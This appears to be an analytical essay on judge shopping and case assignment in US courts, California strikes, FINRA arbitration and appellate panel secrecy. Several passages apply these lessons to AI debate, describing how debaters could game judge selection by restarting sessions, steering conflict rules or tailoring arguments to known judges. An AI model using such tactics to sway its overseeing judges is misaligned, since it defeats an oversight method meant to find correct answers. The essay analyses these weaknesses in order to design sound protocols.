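If the clerk deals from a deck, extra draws help even more, because each unwanted judge's card leaves the deck once drawn. With nine judges and one card for each, five cards from a full deck include the preferred judge 56% of the time, compared with 45% for five independent draws.

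Geoffrey Fieger, a Michigan trial lawyer, used the simplest method. He filed a batch of nearly identical complaints, waited to see which judge each one drew, and dropped all but the one that had reached a judge he liked. In *In re Fieger* (1999), the federal appeals court for the region upheld a sanction against him. Without a penalty, the method is cheap. A plaintiff with an 11% chance of drawing a favorable judge needs to file 20 copies for a 90% chance of getting one. That would have cost $8,100 in 2024, when the fee for a federal civil suit was $405.

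In an AI debate, a new session might cost almost nothing, so a party could start hundreds. Suppose a cap limits each judge's chance of being drawn to 1%. A party that can cancel and restart 200 times still has an 87% chance of getting a particular judge. A cap therefore needs to be paired with a rule that a restarted debate keeps its judge.

### Dropping a case and starting again

Plaintiffs may also want a redraw to avoid the judge they were assigned. If a plaintiff finds a third of a court's judges unacceptable, one redraw cuts the chance of getting one of them from 33% to 11%.

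In April 2022 two teams of lawyers challenged an Alabama law that made it a crime to give puberty blockers or hormones to transgender minors. One team sued in the Northern District of Alabama and the other in the Middle District. The second team marked its case as related to an earlier one before a judge it preferred. Both cases ended up with Judge Liles Burke in the Northern District, and some of the lawyers thought they had almost no chance before him. Both teams dropped their suits, and within days some of the lawyers filed a new one in the Middle District with different plaintiffs.

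The court reassigned the new case to Burke, who granted the emergency order the lawyers had wanted. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers* reports that Burke later said their fears of prejudice had been "for naught".

By then Burke had already raised the possibility of judge shopping in an order, and the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts had set up a panel to investigate. *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2024), a sealed report finished in October 2023, found that eleven lawyers had committed misconduct. In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three of them. According to the ABA Journal, he chose them because he thought they had deflected responsibility and had not apologised sincerely. One of the three, Carl Charles of the gay and transgender rights group Lambda Legal, had not been on the team that filed the new suit.

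Burke also referred Charles for criminal investigation, and prosecutors charged him with lying to the inquiry, as Reuters' *LBGTQ rights lawyer indicted for lying during Alabama 'judge shopping' inquiry* (2025) describes. A sealed order had dismissed the charge by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026).

The three lawyers appealed the sanctions. A federal rule lets plaintiffs drop a suit without permission until the other side has answered it or asked for summary judgment, and the lawyers say they only wanted a randomly assigned judge. Seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law doesn't forbid judge shopping. The Alabama judges defended the sanctions in December 2025, and in January 2026 two of the lawyers were still urging the appeals court to overturn the sanctions, according to the case history in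 Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*.

The lawyers have a fair point about the rule, which applies regardless of why a plaintiff is leaving. But using it to get rid of one judge and draw another defeats the purpose of random assignment, even if the rule allows it. The inquiry and the sanctions took almost three years and depended largely on what the lawyers had been thinking.

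New York's court has a rule that is easier to apply and doesn't depend on motive. If a plaintiff drops a case and refiles it, or files one that is "essentially the same", the case goes back to the original judge. The lawyers must tell the clerk about the earlier case. But a district's rule binds only that district, and the Alabama lawyers had filed their new case in another one. The new draw failed to help them only because the second court gave the case to Burke.

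The law professor Josh Blackman mentions that litigants can also file the same complaint in several districts at once and hope for a good draw in one of them. Challengers to a national policy can get much the same effect without trickery, because different groups often sue in different places. If each of four groups has a 40% chance of drawing a sympathetic judge, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. Before *CASA*, one such judge could often block the policy for everyone.

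### Hiring the judge's nephew

Defendants can't dismiss a case to get a new judge, but their choice of lawyer can force a judge off it. Federal law requires a judge to step aside if a close relative is a lawyer in the case. Chief Judge U.W. Clemon of the Northern District of Alabama had a nephew, Terry Price, who defended companies in employment suits. By 1995, the arrival of Price's firm had forced Clemon off fifteen cases in two and a half years.

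The court responded in 1996 with a standing order. If a party adds or replaces a lawyer partway through a case and the change would disqualify the judge, the court presumes that this was the purpose unless the party shows otherwise. Parties rarely admit such a motive, so without the presumption almost none would be caught.

In April 2002 employees sued the telephone company BellSouth over race discrimination in promotions, and Clemon got the case. Eleven days later Price appeared for BellSouth, and the employees asked another trial judge, Lynwood Smith, to remove him. According to *In re BellSouth Corporation* (Anderson, 2003), Smith found that BellSouth had faced 204 suits in the district since 1991, divided among 19 judges, and had hired Price in four of them. Three of those four had started with Clemon. If Clemon got one case in nineteen and BellSouth chose its lawyers without regard to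 the judge, he would get at least three of the four about once in 1,800 tries. Smith discounted the fourth case because Price had entered it only after the dispute over his role began.

Smith removed Price as BellSouth's lawyer. A clerk then corrected her testimony and said that Clemon had not been chosen at random. The employees had marked their suit as related to another one that Clemon was handling, and someone in the clerk's office had sent it to him for that reason, against normal procedure. Smith stood by his decision to remove Price but ordered a proper random draw, which happened to pick Smith himself, so BellSouth still escaped Clemon.

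The appeals court left Smith's ruling in place, though it called the issues difficult and said only that BellSouth had not met the heavy burden for an extraordinary order. Judge Tjoflat dissented, arguing that Clemon had to withdraw automatically when his nephew entered the case. Taken literally, that reading would let anyone who can hire a judge's relative veto that judge. The majority's approach limits this veto but requires courts to guess why a company picked its lawyer.

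A conflict rule for AI debates could have the same flaw. If a model may not judge a debater made by its own developer, a party can disqualify a judge it dislikes by entering a debater from that judge's developer. Finalizing the debaters before drawing the judge avoids the problem. Courts can't easily do this, because a defendant often hires its lawyers only after the plaintiff has filed.

### One draw and fourteen years of cases

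Related-case rules send related suits to the same judge. When a frequent litigant complained that one judge got all his cases, Easterbrook (2008), in *In re Complaint Against a Judicial Officer*, replied that courts commonly do this so that several judges don't each have to learn the same dispute. The rules also stop a plaintiff from getting a new judge by filing a slightly different suit. But they let a plaintiff who likes the first judge keep returning to that judge, as patent owners did in Waco.

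New York's stop-and-frisk litigation is the best-known example. In 1999 Judge Shira Scheindlin received *Daniels v. City of New York*, a case about racial profiling in police street stops, by random draw. She then presided over an unbroken run of such cases, according to the Michigan Journal of Race & Law's *The Appearance of Impartiality in New York City’s Stop-and-Frisk Litigation*. At a hearing in *Daniels*, she suggested that the lawyers bring a new case and mark it as related. The plaintiffs in *Floyd* marked their suit as related to *Daniels*, which had ended a month earlier. Scheindlin accepted it, then accepted *Davis* as related to *Floyd* and later *Ligon* as related to *Davis*.

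In August 2013 she ruled that the police department's stops violated the Constitution. That autumn the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, took the cases away from her, citing her press interviews and the way *Floyd* had reached her. Macfarlane had already criticised the related-case rule in *The Danger of Nonrandom Case Assignment*, which circulated as a draft before the ruling. The trial court adopted some of Macfarlane's proposed changes in December 2013.

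Baher Azmy, writing to the *New York Times* on behalf of the *Floyd* plaintiffs, denied that they had bypassed the draw. He wrote that the rules required lawyers to mark similar cases as related, and that those who didn't risked a financial penalty. His account clears the lawyers of trickery but strengthens the case against the rule, because a single draw had let one judge's views shape a whole area of law for fourteen years while everyone involved could say that they had followed procedure.

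New York's rules are now tighter. Cases are not related merely because they raise the same legal issue or involve the same parties, and both must normally still be pending, except when the new case seeks to enforce a settlement in the old one. Since *Daniels* was over, *Floyd* would presumably go into the draw today, unless its lawyers framed it as an attempt to enforce the *Daniels* settlement. The judge with the older case still decides first whether to take the new one, but a committee of judges can overrule an acceptance and send the case to the draw.

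### Steering from inside the court

A chief judge or clerk who controls assignments can steer a case without any of these manoeuvres. In 1963 Judge Ben Cameron, who sat on the federal appeals court for much of the Deep South, publicly accused his chief judge of filling the panels in desegregation cases with sympathetic colleagues. Appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three, so choosing two of the judges can be enough to decide the outcome.

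Many scholars have assumed that appeals courts form these panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested this for the twelve regional appeals courts. They collected all 10,364 panels that heard oral argument from September 2008 to August 2013 and counted the Republican appointees among the three judges on each. Then they had a computer form the same number of panels at random from the same judges, weighting each judge by how often he or she had sat. They repeated this 100,000 times and compared the real counts with the simulated averages.

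The D.C., Second, Eighth and Ninth Circuits each differed from the simulations by an amount that chance would produce less than one time in ten. The Ninth, which covers the western states, differed most. It had 505 panels with no Republican appointees, where Chilton and Levy expected 442 based on the simulations, and 900 panels with exactly one, where they expected 999. If all twelve courts had assigned panels at random, there would be less than a 3% chance that four or more differed this much.

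That result depends heavily on what counts as one panel. Chilton and Levy counted three judges who sat together on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday as three panels. But if the court drew those judges once for the whole week, counting them three times makes a coincidence look like a pattern. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014) raised this objection to an early draft of the study in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft* and thought it might account for all the findings. They also showed that the draft's many overlapping tests would flag most courts even if every panel were random. The published version addresses this second problem by using a single test for each court.

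Chilton and Levy also reran the analysis excluding repeat sittings by the same three judges within a week. This left 6,675 panels, and only the Second and Ninth Circuits still stood out. If all twelve courts assigned judges at random, two or more would stand out about a third of the time. A result like the Ninth Circuit's has a 1% chance of occurring in any one random court, but about an 11% chance of occurring in at least one of twelve. Chilton and Levy prefer their first count, because keeping some panels together longer than others may itself be a departure from randomness. The second count more directly tests whether the draw was fair, and it gives only weak evidence that it was not.

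The courts' open scheduling practices are a better reason to doubt that assignment is strictly random. Levy studied several of the courts and found that they space out sittings, work around holidays and let senior judges choose their dates. Chilton and Levy had no reason to suspect anything worse.

Statistical tests are a weak defence against a dishonest official. If someone quietly raised a judge's share of cases from 11% to 15%, a standard test would need about 500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Such tests cannot detect an official who steers only the one case that matters.

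### Germany and Poland

Germany tries to remove the official's discretion altogether. Under Article 101 of its constitution, nobody may be deprived of their lawful judge, meaning the one whom general rules designated before the case arose. Before each year begins, a board of judges in each court adopts a plan that distributes that year's cases by neutral features such as subject, order of arrival or the first letter of the defendant's surname. The board can change the plan during the year only for reasons such as illness or overload. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court held that when a panel has more members than a case needs, written rules must also determine in advance which of them will sit.

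A party who gets the wrong judge can therefore claim a constitutional violation, but normally has to show that the error was arbitrary and not just an innocent mistake in applying the plan. Litigants in the United States have no such right, as *Sinito* shows.

The German system guards mainly against governments and court presidents hand-picking judges. It does less to stop the parties from choosing one, since anyone who can read the plan may be able to work out who will hear a case. For instance, if the plan assigns cases by the first defendant's surname, a plaintiff suing two people could pick the judge by deciding whom to name first, unless the plan has a rule to prevent this. Random assignment makes the judge harder to predict, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the draw.

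Poland ran into that difficulty after its courts began using software run by the justice ministry in 2018 to draw judges at random, with adjustments for workload. The government was then bringing the courts under closer political control, so its critics wanted to know how the program worked. The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm to a civil-society group, arguing that it was technical material and not public information. Poland's highest administrative court ruled in 2021 that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry then released a description of it.

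People can use a description of the program to criticise its rules, such as how they weight judges who have fallen behind, but not to confirm that the program followed those rules in a particular case. They couldn't confirm this even with the full source code, because the ministry could run a different version, or run the right one twice and keep the result it preferred.

### A draw that anyone can repeat

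A better procedure would let outsiders recompute each result. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has used such a procedure for more than twenty years to choose which volunteers serve on the committee that nominates its leaders. A court could adapt it as follows.

First, the court publishes a numbered list of tickets. With ten judges, it might give each judge two tickets, for a total of 20 numbered 0 to 19. A judge who takes half the usual caseload might get only one. Next, the court registers the new case under a docket number and names a public random value that doesn't exist yet. This could be the next day's state lottery numbers, or the value that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology will publish at noon. Once the value appears, anyone can combine it with the docket number and divide the result by the number of tickets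 (20 here). The remainder is the number of the winning ticket.

Suppose the docket number is 412 and the public value turns out to be 7,301,946. They add up to 7,302,358, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 20, so the case goes to the judge who holds ticket 18. A newspaper or the losing party can redo the calculation in a minute.

Plain addition, however, would give consecutive tickets to cases with consecutive docket numbers, so a plaintiff who filed twenty copies in a row would be sure of getting every judge on the list. A real system would first run the docket number and the public value through a hash function, a standard calculation that anyone can repeat but that gives unrelated results for neighbouring numbers.

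The order of the steps matters more than the arithmetic. If the value is already public when the plaintiff files, the plaintiff can calculate who the judge would be and delay filing until the draw gives a better one. If the court can change the list once the value is known, it can move a favoured judge to the winning ticket. An official who can declare a technical fault and use the next day's value can redraw, so the court should publish every draw, including failed ones. The public value also has to come from somebody who has no stake in the case and can't choose the value.

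This procedure would have settled the argument about whether Cannon was assigned the documents case by chance, and it would have exposed the mistake that sent the BellSouth suit to Clemon. It wouldn't have caught Fieger, because each of his copies went through a fair draw. It also wouldn't show whether a case exempted from the draw as "related" should have been.

This check also can't detect a slanted pool. Houston's draw between two judges could have passed it every time, and so could Amarillo's, where the list would have only one name. Somebody has to decide which judges go on the list and how many tickets each one gets, and outsiders can only evaluate those decisions from who is on the list and how they rule.

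## Letting both sides strike or rank judges

A court can let both parties influence which judge hears their case, instead of relying on chance alone. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping*, a 2026 article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, treats judge shopping in patent suits and in challenges to federal policy as one problem. It argues that plaintiffs in both seek out judges for their procedures as well as their views, and that so many litigants have learned the benefits that reforms confined to one court or one area of law won't end the practice. It reluctantly concludes that the only realistic solution may be to let both parties do it to some extent.

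That may be too pessimistic about reforms in a single court, given how far the lottery cut patent filings in Waco. But northern Texas could decline to adopt strikes just as it declined a lottery, so Congress would probably have to require either one. Unlike a lottery, strikes could work in a place like Amarillo without any change in how the court assigns cases. A plaintiff could still file there to get Judge Kacsmaryk, but the government could then strike him from the case.

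### One strike each in California

California's state courts have let parties strike judges since 1957. Under *Section 170.6* (2024) of the California Code of Civil Procedure, a party or its lawyer swears that the judge is prejudiced against them, without having to prove it, and another judge takes the case. Each side normally gets one strike per case. When one judge is to handle the whole case, the deadline is generally 15 days after notice of the assignment in a civil case and 10 in a criminal one.

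The argument for the rule is that bias is hard to prove and a party with a hostile judge may have no other way to get a different one. JD Supra quotes the law professor J. W. Stempel, who calls the freedom to avoid a "claim-killing" judge a "small but workable solution".

The effect of a strike is larger when one office appears in most of a judge's cases. Groban (2026), in *J.O. v. Superior Court*, describes how Orange County's prosecutors removed Judge Thomas Goethals from 46 of 49 murder cases after he found that their office had committed misconduct. Murder trials went to judges who normally handled shorter cases, and backlogs grew for both kinds of case.

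*J.O.* came from San Joaquin County, where a man under a court-ordered conservatorship alleged that the county's lawyers began striking Judge Erin Guy Castillo from all their conservatorship cases after she admonished one of them. His lawyer estimated that they filed about 325 strikes in less than four months. The court then moved her to a department that hears misdemeanours, traffic offences and small claims.

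California's supreme court did not decide whether this was true, but in May 2026 it overruled its 1977 decision that had prevented judges from looking into such campaigns. A court may now ask whether a party really believed the judge was prejudiced if the other side objects in time and offers initial evidence of bad-faith strikes against that judge across many cases. Disliking a judge's views on the law doesn't count as prejudice.

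A federal version of the rule would immediately face this problem. The Justice Department could strike Kacsmaryk from every policy suit in Amarillo, as his critics would want. But if it struck him because of how he reads the law, it would be doing what the California court condemned. Courts would again have to determine a party's motives, as they did with BellSouth's choice of lawyer.

Small courts pose another difficulty. Groban points out that in a county with two judges, striking one from every case practically selects the other. If the opponent then strikes the other judge, the chair of the state's Judicial Council has to send a judge from elsewhere.

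Weiner (2026) points out in *There are other options to peremptory challenge* that parties in California's civil, probate and family cases can also select a judge under Section 638. Both sides must agree to the selection, so it doesn't raise the same worry.

### Five judges in a row

Suppose a court has five judges, numbered from 1, the most favourable to the plaintiff, to 5, the most favourable to the defendant. The parties take turns striking a name until one is left. The defendant strikes 1, the plaintiff strikes 5, the defendant strikes 2 and the plaintiff strikes 4, so judge 3 gets the case. Each side can remove the two judges it likes least, so whoever goes first, neither side can get a judge it prefers to judge 3 if the other strikes carefully.

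California's rule favors middle judges less strongly, because the court draws a judge first and each side can then reject one draw. If the judges are evenly spaced and both sides use their strikes well, judge 3 gets about 53% of the cases and each of the others gets about 12%.

Now suppose that only the defendant knows the order. With alternate strikes, the plaintiff has to strike at random, while the defendant goes first and always removes the lowest number left. Judge 3 now gets the case only a quarter of the time, and judges 4 and 5 are equally likely to get it otherwise. Under California's rule, a plaintiff who can't tell the judges apart has no reason to strike, but the defendant still has one.

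| Procedure | Chance of judge 3 when both sides know the judges | Average judge when only the defendant knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw alone | 20% | 3 |
| Random draw, then up to one strike each | 53% | 3.75 |
| Alternate strikes | 100% | 4.125 |

When both sides know the judges, the average is 3 under every procedure, and strikes only make extreme judges less likely. A plaintiff who doesn't know the judges does best with the plain lottery and worst with the procedure that gives each side the most strikes.

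### Investors against brokers

American investors' contracts with their brokers almost always send disputes to arbitration, where private decision-makers issue binding rulings. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, runs the process. For much of the period since 2007, it sent both sides a random list of ten arbitrators for each seat on the panel. Each side could strike up to four names and ranked the rest, and FINRA appointed the arbitrator with the best combined rank. In 2017, it lengthened the list of public arbitrators, those from outside the industry, to 15 names and gave each side six strikes.

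Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was to investors, adjusting for the type of case. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less in the median case.

The industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than the consumer-friendly ones. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, their strikes would cancel out and a friendly reputation wouldn't help an arbitrator get chosen. Egan and colleagues had the original lists for 536 cases, and these suggest that the brokerage firms were better at striking arbitrators they didn't want. The firms reportedly keep private rankings for this purpose. Their advantage grew with experience and shrank when the investor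 hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

The arbitrators also have a reason to change how they rule. They earn fees only when the parties choose them, and if only the firms know the arbitrators' records, it is safest not to annoy the firms. This resembles forum selling, except that the arbitrators are paid by the case. Using a model of this competition fitted to their data, Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of the increase would come from ending the firms' advantage in striking, and 40% from arbitrators no longer competing to please them.

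The 50% figure is firmer because it comes from comparing arbitrators with one another. That comparison can't detect a bias that all arbitrators share, so the 40% figure depends on the model. The model's predictions about reform are still worth taking seriously because they contradict what reformers expected. It predicts that giving each side more strikes would lower awards, and that doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by $45,000 because arbitrators would have more money to lose by displeasing a firm.

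Unequal knowledge of the judges could arise in AI debate too. A debater whose developer has run thousands of practice debates before the available judges would have the same kind of advantage over its opponent as the brokers have over the investor.

### When honest rankings don't pay

Striking and ranking can also go wrong when both sides know the arbitrators well, as unions and employers often do. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) studies a common version in which each side strikes just under half the names and ranks the rest. With five names, each side strikes two and ranks three, so if their preferences are exactly opposed, only the middle name remains.

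But the parties may agree about some names, because both want an arbitrator who is quick, competent and not too expensive. Suppose a union prefers five arbitrators in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the employer prefers them in the order B, A, C, D, E. If both are honest, they strike D and E, and a coin toss decides between A and B. The union can do better by striking B and E, so that A wins. But if the employer likewise strikes A and E, the case goes to C, whom both sides like less than A or B.

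De Clippel and colleagues set two standards for choosing an arbitrator: no other arbitrator should suit both sides better, and each side should get at least its middle choice. They proved that when the two sides submit their choices simultaneously and respond strategically to each other, no procedure can guarantee that both standards are met for every pair of preferences.

They propose a procedure called shortlisting, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses the arbitrator from those three. If the union goes first, it offers A together with D and E, the two the employer likes least, and the employer takes A. If the employer goes first, B gets the case. A coin toss can decide who goes first. With the five judges in a row, shortlisting again selects judge 3.

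De Clippel and colleagues compared the procedures in an experiment with 158 students at New York University. Over 40 rounds, pairs of students chose among five options worth between nothing and a dollar to each student. The table gives the share of results that failed at least one of the two standards.

| The two players' preferences | Strike and rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
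| Opposed only over the top two options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over first and third choice, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| Opposed in part, in a less regular pattern | 21% | 10% |

The share of students who struck and ranked honestly ranged from 50% when preferences were completely opposed to 26% in the last row. Shortlisting did better in every row, though the gap in the third is too small to mean much. In that row, the player going first could have offered the shared second choice but often offered only their own favourite and two bad options. Some opponents gave up money by taking a bad option, apparently to punish the greed.

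The gains from shortlisting were modest. When the two players' preferences were only partly opposed, it raised their combined earnings by five cents or less, from totals between $1.26 and $1.67. When preferences were completely opposed, practice removed most of the difference between the two methods. Among students who met that case late in the session, strike and rank failed 11% of the time and shortlisting 13%. In an AI debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so the debaters' preferences over judges should be almost completely opposed, and shortlisting would probably offer little.

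### Debating tournaments

School debating tournaments in the United States have a similar system called mutual judge preference, which the coach Jim Menick explains in Rostrum's *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing* (2013). Before the tournament, each team grades every judge from 1 (the best) to 6 (a strike). For each round, the organisers look for the best judge to whom both teams gave the same grade.

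At first, mainly the teams that travelled the national circuit bothered to grade judges. They knew the judges and favoured a different style of debating from the more traditional teams. If only one team had submitted grades, the organisers followed them, so circuit teams kept getting their favourite judges against traditional opponents. Menick thinks this nearly guaranteed that the circuit style would win, though he bases this on experience rather than figures.

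The remedy was to require coaches to label the judges they brought as circuit, traditional or newcomer, so that a team that knew nothing else about a judge could grade by label. As more traditional teams graded this way, debates between the two styles increasingly went to judges whom both sides had graded 3 or even 4. Debaters had to learn to persuade someone who didn't already share their taste, which Menick counts as a benefit. FINRA's investors have a harder task, because an arbitrator's leanings are less easy to label.

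Requiring equal grades can leave both teams with a judge they like less. Under FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging*, the rules a debating league adopted for a 2024–25 trial, a judge whom both teams grade C gets the round ahead of one graded A by one team and B by the other. This is a reasonable trade if the main worry is favouritism, because neither team gets a judge it likes more than its opponent does.

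### The judges whom strikes remove

Strikes can also keep useful judges from deciding cases. Groban worries that frequent litigants can push out judges trained for specialised courts, such as family or mental health courts, and so waste their knowledge. He also cites a state committee's staff memo about Yolo County, where prosecutors struck the county's only Hispanic judge from felony cases. Defence lawyers complained of discrimination, but the presiding judge could not act without a record of the prosecutors' intent. FGCCFL's system offers some protection against this by slightly favouring judges who add diversity.

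Alternate strikes also remove judges with unusual views. When both sides know the five judges in the example, every case goes to judge 3, whereas a lottery would give each judge a fifth of the cases. Some of the judges at the ends may be biased, but others may have noticed something their colleagues missed.

On questions with a right answer, the side that is wrong has a reason to strike the most accurate judge. California's supreme court warned of this in 1938, when it invalidated an earlier law that let parties remove a judge without swearing an oath. The court said a party's only real objection to a judge might be that he would be fair.

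Suppose five AI judges give the right verdict 95%, 90%, 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. The debater with the false answer strikes the best two and the debater with the true answer strikes the worst two, leaving the 70% judge to decide. A random draw from all five would be right 76% of the time. But strikes would do better than a random draw if most of the judges were good and a few were terrible.

Finally, parties have to see the names to strike them. After alternate strikes, both sides know who will decide before they make most of their arguments. An administrator could reduce this problem by collecting the strikes privately, drawing one of the remaining names at random and keeping the result secret. With ten names and four strikes each, at least two names remain. But a party that has studied the list could still tailor its arguments to the few judges its opponent was unlikely to strike.

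## When the parties learn who will judge them

A random draw stops the plaintiff from choosing the judge. But a federal trial court announces the result near the start of a case, so both sides can then tailor almost everything they write to that judge. To prevent this as well, a court would have to use a sealed assignment, which keeps the judge's name secret until the arguments are complete.

### What choosing and knowing are worth

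Suppose a party can make one of several arguments, and let u(a, j) be its chance of winning with argument a before judge j. The opponent's argument stays fixed for now. Let p_j be the chance of drawing judge j.

A party that can choose its judge takes the best pairing of judge and argument:

choice = max over j and a of u(a, j).

If the court draws the judge and announces the name before argument, the party accepts the judge it gets and picks the best argument for that judge. On average it wins with probability

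announced draw = Σ_j p_j · max_a u(a, j).

If the court keeps the name sealed, the party has to settle on one argument for whoever turns up:

sealed draw = max_a Σ_j p_j · u(a, j).

These values can only stay level or fall from choice to announced draw to sealed draw. The value of an announced draw is the average of the party's best chances before each judge, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, which is the value of choice. Under a sealed draw, the party picks the argument that does best on average. Before any particular judge, that argument does no better than the one the party would have picked had it known the judge's name, so its average can't exceed the value of the announced draw.

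Keeping the judge's name secret makes no difference if the same argument is best before every judge, as might be true when one document decides the dispute. If a party's best chance of winning is the same before every judge, choosing the judge gives it no advantage over being told the name of one drawn at random.

The following numbers are invented. A party has three arguments, each tailored to a different judge, and a general argument that does fairly well before all three.

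| Argument | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Written for judge 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Written for judge 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| General | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A party that can choose its judge picks judge 1 and wins 0.9 of the time. If the judge is drawn at random with equal odds and the party is told the name, it wins 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 of the time depending on the judge, which averages 0.8. If the name is kept secret, the party's best option is the general argument, which wins 0.6 of the time. In this example, choosing and knowing the judge raises the party's win rate by 0.3. Random assignment removes only a third of that gain, and secrecy removes the rest.

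Keeping the judge's name secret helps less if the party can guess it. Suppose judge 1 gets a share q of the cases. The argument written for judge 1 wins with probability 0.4 + 0.5q, which beats the general argument once q passes 40%. At the 45% share that two of Fort Worth's judges each have, a party with these arguments would write for judge 1 without being told who the judge is, and would win 62.5% of the time. Capping each judge's share below 40% would make the general argument the better choice again.

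### When both sides tailor

Both sides learn who the judge is, so both can tailor their arguments. Suppose each side wins half the time with general arguments, and if only one side tailors its arguments to the judge, its chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points. If both tailor, the gains cancel and each side is back at 50%. Each still has a reason to tailor, because it would win only 30% of the time if it stopped and its opponent didn't.

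The gains from tailoring don't cancel when one side knows the judges better. If tailoring adds 25 points to one side's chance of winning and 10 to the other's, the better-informed side wins 65% of the time. The other side wins 35%, less than it would have under a sealed draw, even though both sides learned the same name. The fixed order of the three values therefore holds only while the opponent doesn't react. Brokerage firms that keep private rankings of arbitrators would presumably benefit from such an announcement at the expense of most of their customers.

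A judge's habits may also help only one side. If a judge is known for distrusting federal agencies, a challenger has an obvious way to frame the case, while the agency's lawyers may have nothing comparable to offer.

The two sides' gains from tailoring can also cancel out over many cases but not in any single case. Suppose each side would have an even chance before either of two judges if both sides used general arguments. Tailoring to one judge adds 30 percentage points to the first side's chance of winning and 10 to the second side's, and for the other judge the figures are reversed. If the judges hear equal numbers of cases, each side still wins half overall, but it wins 70% before one judge and 30% before the other.

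Even when both sides gain equally from knowing the judge, the verdicts may get worse. Suppose the side that is right wins 75% of the time when both make general arguments, because the evidence favours it. If both sides instead use their space for what this judge likes to hear, that might fall to 60%. A litigant who is right in half of its disputes would still win half of them, but more of the verdicts would be wrong. This matters a great deal in AI debate because its purpose is to find the right answer.

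Some tailoring of arguments helps the judge. 717 Madison Place's *Article suggestion*, a post on a patent law blog, points out that a lawyer who knew the panel would know how much technical explanation to give. In an electronics case, judges trained as electrical engineers need less explanation than other judges. Both this kind of tailoring and flattery raise the chance of winning before a particular judge, so a win rate can't be used to tell them apart.

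### When appeals courts name their panels

Trial judges could hardly stay anonymous, since they rule on schedules, motions and evidence for months. Appeals courts can withhold judges' names more easily because lawyers do most of their arguing in written briefs. The lawyers then appear before three judges for a short oral argument, often 15 minutes a side. *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, a two-part article on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, reports that every federal appeals court withholds the names until the briefs are in.

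The courts differ in how long they wait after that. *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, lists the practice of all 13 courts. Some count from the start of the session, the block of days on which a panel sits, and others count from the argument itself.

| Notice of the judges' names | Courts |
|---|---|
| About a month | Eighth Circuit, D.C. Circuit |
| Two to three weeks | Third, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |
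| About a week | First, Second, Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits |
| None before the day of argument | Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits |

The D.C. Circuit usually posts the panel on its website 30 days before argument and will not disclose it earlier (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Argument typically takes place at least 45 days after the last brief, so lawyers usually finish their briefs at least two weeks before they learn the judges' names. After that, they can tailor only the oral argument and a few short filings, such as letters of up to 350 words about newly found authorities.

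The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, doesn't name the judges until one hour before the argument is due to start, according to its *Daily Schedule*. Under its *Internal Operating Procedures* (2022), a computer forms panels at random from the available judges and matches them with cases in which all the briefs are in. Under the same procedures, the clerk ordinarily signs any order the panel has to issue before argument, so that a judge's signature doesn't cause "premature disclosure".

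Lawyers can sometimes predict which judges will hear their case and write with those judges in mind. When the Supreme Court sends a case back, both courts generally return it to the judges who had it before. The Federal Circuit also tries to give a later appeal in the same case to the earlier panel, or at least to the judge who wrote the opinion.

An archived version of the Fourth Circuit's *Oral Argument Calendar* states that the court does not disclose the panel until the morning of argument. In *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* (Maryland Appellate Blog, 2013), an advocate on the train to the court in Richmond, Virginia, described knowing the record, the cases and the argument but having to wait until 8:30 the next morning to learn the judges' names.

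Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit explained the practice by saying that lawyers should prepare "to face the circuit as a whole", because an opinion speaks for the court, not for its author. He added that many lawyers still try to remind judges of what they wrote in earlier opinions.

Other lawyers think the courts worry too much. Trial Ad Notes (2006) lists several reasons for announcing panels early, including that lawyers can look for grounds to ask a judge to step aside and that newcomers can read up on judges the regulars already know. The Race to the Bottom agrees that surprise favours the regulars and the big firms. An hour's notice may be the worst arrangement for a newcomer, because only a lawyer who already knows the judges can do much with it, and even then only adjust a few points. A month's notice lets the newcomer catch up, and if the judges' names stay hidden until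 the argument is over, neither lawyer can tailor the argument to them.

The Race to the Bottom also argues that tailoring a brief would gain little, because space is limited, most of it has to go to arguments that can persuade the whole panel, and the panel may change. This is partly right, because a party needs two votes out of three. Suppose the three invented judges sit together and vote independently. The general argument wins at least two votes about 65% of the time. The argument written for judge 1 is more likely to win that judge's vote but less likely to win the other two, and it wins a majority only about 59% of the time. A lawyer who learned the names of this panel would therefore still do best with the general argument. Tailoring can help before a single trial judge, whose vote is the only one needed, and it is more likely to help before a panel where two of the three judges think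 alike.

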